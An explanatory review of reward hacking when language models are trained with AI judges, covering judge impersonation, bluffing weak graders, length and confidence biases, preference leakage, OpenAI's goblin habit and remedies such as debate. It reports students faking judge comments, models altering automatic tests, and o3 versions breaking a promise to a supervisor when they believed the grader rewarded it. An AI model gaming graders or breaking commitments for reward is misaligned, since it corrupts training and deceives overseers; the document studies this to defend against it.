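Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class student on competition-style maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems. A student trained only on its verdicts surpassed it, peaking at 72.6%, but then the student's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The student had started inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through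 training these appeared in about 90% of its answers. Ordinary worked solutions don't contain such comments, so the student would not have learned to write them by copying the judge's solutions.

### Why a stronger student can exploit more

A judge's flaw may take skill to exploit. For example, the tutor might accept every right solution to a set of hard problems and reject clumsy wrong ones, but a well-written bluff can fool it. Two students can each try to solve a problem or bluff.

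| | Weaker student | Stronger student |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts accepted (all of them right) | 20% | 40% |
| Bluffs accepted (all of them wrong) | 10% | 90% |
| Strategy with the higher reward | Honest attempt | Bluff |
| Solutions accepted after training | 20% | 90% |
| Solutions actually right after training | 20% | 0% |

Before training, the stronger student was twice as good at the problems as the weaker one, but afterwards it gets none of them right. Both students have the same judge, but only the stronger one can write bluffs good enough to make bluffing worthwhile. If it could solve 95% of the problems honestly, bluffing would give it no advantage. The danger is greatest on problems that a student can't yet solve but can already convince the judge it has solved.

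Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that exploitation depends on difficulty. They ran 12 pairs of training runs that differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the student exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. They used GRPO, which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts one attempt out of eight, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.47, but if it accepts seven, each gets only 0.35. An attempt that fools the judge therefore influences training most when nearly all the other attempts fail.

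Training can also reinforce a worthless answer only if the student produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the student produced each kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the student first exploited the kind with the highest product. In only six of them was this also the kind the judge accepted most often. To get these results, they had to plant the worthless answers in the student's earlier training, because the original student produced them in just 19 of 174,760 responses. In the control runs without planting, the student exploited nothing within 300 steps. A flaw in the judge that did no harm with one student can therefore matter with its successor, if the successor is more likely to produce answers that exploit it.

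Evidence on whether stronger students exploit judges more in practice is mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that in one environment, exploitation appeared only above a certain model size. But in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all exploited a weak judge to a similar degree. The share of newly rewarded items that were wrong rose by about 25 percentage points at each size, and the larger students still did better by an independent measure. In *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents, stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, though every model had some gap.

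The quality of the judge may matter more than the gap between judge and student. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained students with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths under eight different judges, most of them larger than the students. Judges that started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less deeply. With the weakest Qwen judge, the smaller student's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to 100%. Many of the accepted answers looked competent. One did every step correctly until it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

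With only 12 pairings of student and judge, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap in ability between the two. Only one judge was smaller than its student, so the study provides little evidence about judges that are far weaker. Kenton and colleagues kept the student the same and weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, and the student exploited the judge sooner. This change affected both the judge's quality and the gap, so either could explain the result.

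### The goblins

The best-documented case of a faulty reward in a commercial model is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins so often. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and most of it came from a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". These figures imply that the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

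Some of that difference came from the personality's system prompt, which included an instruction to use playful language. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with outputs on the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the outputs with creature words. The account doesn't include how much higher the reward was, but even a small difference can make a habit common, as the theorem example shows.

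The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but over training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI infers that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to everything else. This is plausible, because an update to shared parameters could multiply the odds of a word in many settings at once. But some other part of training might have raised both rates. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI does not report such a run.

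The next step in OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop. Developers reuse text that models write during reinforcement learning as examples for later fine-tuning, so a later model can learn to imitate a habit that an earlier model was rewarded for. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 launched without it. Even so, GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt.

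The newer model had the habit and the fine-tuning data contained it, but it is an inference that the data caused it. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the faulty reward, so the same reward may have reinforced the habit directly. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the personality, but this doesn't establish the cause either, because retiring it also removed the prompt that asked for playful language.

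OpenAI also does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from a model judge, let alone a weaker one. The case still matters for AI judges because any reward with a small, consistent bias could have the same effect. It also shows how the two routes can combine, when one model exploits a score and the next copies the result.

OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but too late for GPT-5.5. It added an instruction to the prompt for its coding tool, Codex, which, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, told the model never to talk about goblins and various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. An instruction like this hides the habit without removing it from the model.

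### Length and confidence

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, which score answers, and found that length affected the scores of all five. The oldest favoured long answers. Several newer ones favoured short answers, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long right one, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt.

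A bias in the judge matters here only if it changes the student, as it did in early experiments by Kenton and colleagues. They trained a critic to persuade the judge that solutions were wrong, and its criticisms grew much longer until it won on almost every problem. They had to limit the critic to 150 words.

Removing a bias can also expose another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model with one of these reward models. With the ordinary reward, the student's confidence and accuracy didn't change. With a length penalty added, its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open trivia questions. Its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the correction had worked. A student can therefore become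 overconfident even without a teacher's confidence to copy.

### Judges that favour their relatives

Some judge models rate their own writing too highly. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet even after controlling for answer length, while one small Llama model rated its own work too low. A similar problem arises when a student is trained on text from a model related to the judge.

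In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a student model, one on text by GPT-4o and the other on text by Gemini 1.5. GPT-4o and Gemini then judged both students. Each student's leakage score is the percentage by which the win rate from its own teacher exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the student's score is 20%. The final figure averages the two students' scores.

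| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect does not appear in every pair of judges, and the score was about zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Where it does appear, the judges don't seem to be recognising their own students, because they did no better than chance when asked to identify them. But a small trained classifier could tell the students apart 82% of the time, so each student's text carried marks of its teacher. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

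The same study directly compares copying and judging. Students that copied a model's text had a leakage score of 23.6%. When the model only chose the better of two answers and the student learned from those choices, the score was 5.2%. This fits the idea that a judge passes on much less of its general style than a teacher does, although a low score doesn't rule out that the student picked up a few habits the judge strongly rewarded.

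Preference leakage also makes it harder to know whether a student has surpassed its teacher. If the teacher or a closely related model grades the student, part of the student's lead may come from the judge's bias toward a familiar style. The bias can also pass to later judges. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges trained on GPT-4's labels and comments learned to favour GPT-4's kind of answer.

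### Students that side with the grader

Training on scores may also give a student a more general tendency to aim for whatever the grader scores highly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports evidence of this. This tendency is hard to detect because a student that aims for high scores behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend whenever the grader scores that behavior highly.

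The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. To make the grader's preferences conflict with those of OpenAI's leadership, they fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy of each on documents that said the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although they needed it to finish a coding task.

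| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it thought would earn reward. The pattern was similar for coding style choices that have no right answer. Beliefs about the grader affected later versions more than earlier ones, while the effect of beliefs about users, leadership and EU law changed little when no grader was involved.

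This result comes from one run of one model, and most of the tests were short coding tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents could also have side effects, although Højmark and colleagues checked several alternative explanations and found none that explained the rise. If the result holds more widely, this is a flaw that a student can't have copied from its judge, since the judge need not try to please graders itself. It would also make other flaws harder to find, because such a student may behave well whenever it expects someone to score it.

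### Is human feedback better?

AI judges have advantages over people. They don't get tired, and a developer can have the same judge assess an answer several times and average the results, as Kenton and colleagues did with eight votes for each solution. But people have many of the same biases, so replacing a model with a person does not guarantee a fairer score. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and AI judges.

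But consistency helps only when the judge is right. Random scoring errors largely average out, as random labeling errors do. Human raters who misjudge 20% of answers at random may therefore do less harm than an AI judge that is wrong on only 5% of questions but always rewards the same wrong answer to each. Averaging more votes from the same judge would not remove those errors.

The choice between human and AI raters therefore depends on which have the worse systematic errors. People do better on some features. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a set of superficial features correlated at +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with people's choices. But an AI judge is much easier to examine before training. Lyu and colleagues could test each suspected flaw on 471 problems, which would be slow and expensive with a panel of people. The case for AI feedback is strongest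 when developers examine the judge this way and correct the flaws they find.

### Remedies

*Checkable rewards.* Where a program can check the answer, it is usually a better grader than a weak model. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, student models reached 77.3% with checked answers, compared with 72.6% with the judge. But a program checks only what it was written to check. It would do nothing about the textbook recommendation, and it can have loopholes. Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks graded by automatic tests, and both learned to alter the tests. When Højmark and colleagues tested these models, one shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2.

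Debate is a partial substitute for checked answers on tasks that don't have them. Kenton and colleagues had a second copy of the student criticise each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closes 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using checked answers, and it stayed near its peak for much longer. That stability may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer without true labels can't tell when to stop training. However, the critic also learned to mislead the judge, and it often bluffed when the judge was weaker.

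*Judges from a different family.* The leakage figures are a good reason to use a judge unrelated to the model that wrote the training text. An unrelated judge shows less favouritism, but it can still be easy to fool. Wang's smaller student was a Qwen model, and by late in training a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters accepted 47% of its wrong answers. Llama and OLMo judges of about the same size accepted 76% and 89%. The related judge was the most reliable of the three, probably because it was already the best at marking.

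A trick learned on one judge can also work on others. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a Llama student with 8 billion parameters under a small Qwen judge. The student learned to write answers that also fooled two much stronger judges from OpenAI. Larger judges that scored without reasoning first were still exploited, but later. In *RLSR* (2025), GPT-4o resisted manipulation that worked on smaller judges, but a developer who has to rely on a weak judge can't count on that resistance. Models from different families also share many errors, so a second judge may approve the same wrong answer.

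Once someone has noticed the goblins, it is easy to filter creature words out of model-written text. But a filter can't remove a habit that nobody has identified, and traits can pass through data that show no sign of them. Training on less model-written text is a blunter method, but it doesn't require knowing what to look for. Li and colleagues found that leakage rose with the share of such text in the training data, and found no threshold below which it disappeared.

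Correcting the judge's scores may work better than rewriting the answers before it scores them. On answers that people had already compared, GPT-4 wrongly favoured its own students 17.8 points more often than it wrongly favoured their rivals. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples cut this gap to 7.3 points, whereas rewriting the answers did not help. As with other inherited flaws, this bias is hard to correct without some true labels.

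Comparing a new model only with its predecessor can reveal a growing habit, such as the goblins, but will miss one that both models have to the same degree. Training a control student for each generation, without the suspect judge or data, can reveal both. Wang trained such controls on true answers. The larger student improved by 5.4 points on new problems, so its failure to improve under the AI judges was due to the judges. The smaller student showed no clear improvement even with true answers, so the judges did not cause its lack of progress. But they did cause its accuracy to collapse. After 150 steps, it was 32% with true answers and 9% with the weakest Qwen judge.

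The comparison has to use text that the trained students write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved to another feature. They found that none of 30 published attempts to remove such biases reported enough evidence to tell which had happened. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together in the trained model's output.

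A full control run of a frontier model would be extremely expensive, so developers would probably have to use smaller models or repeat only the last stage of training. A small control could miss a flaw that only the full-sized student can exploit, but it would still have been a cheap way to test whether the Nerdy reward caused the goblins.
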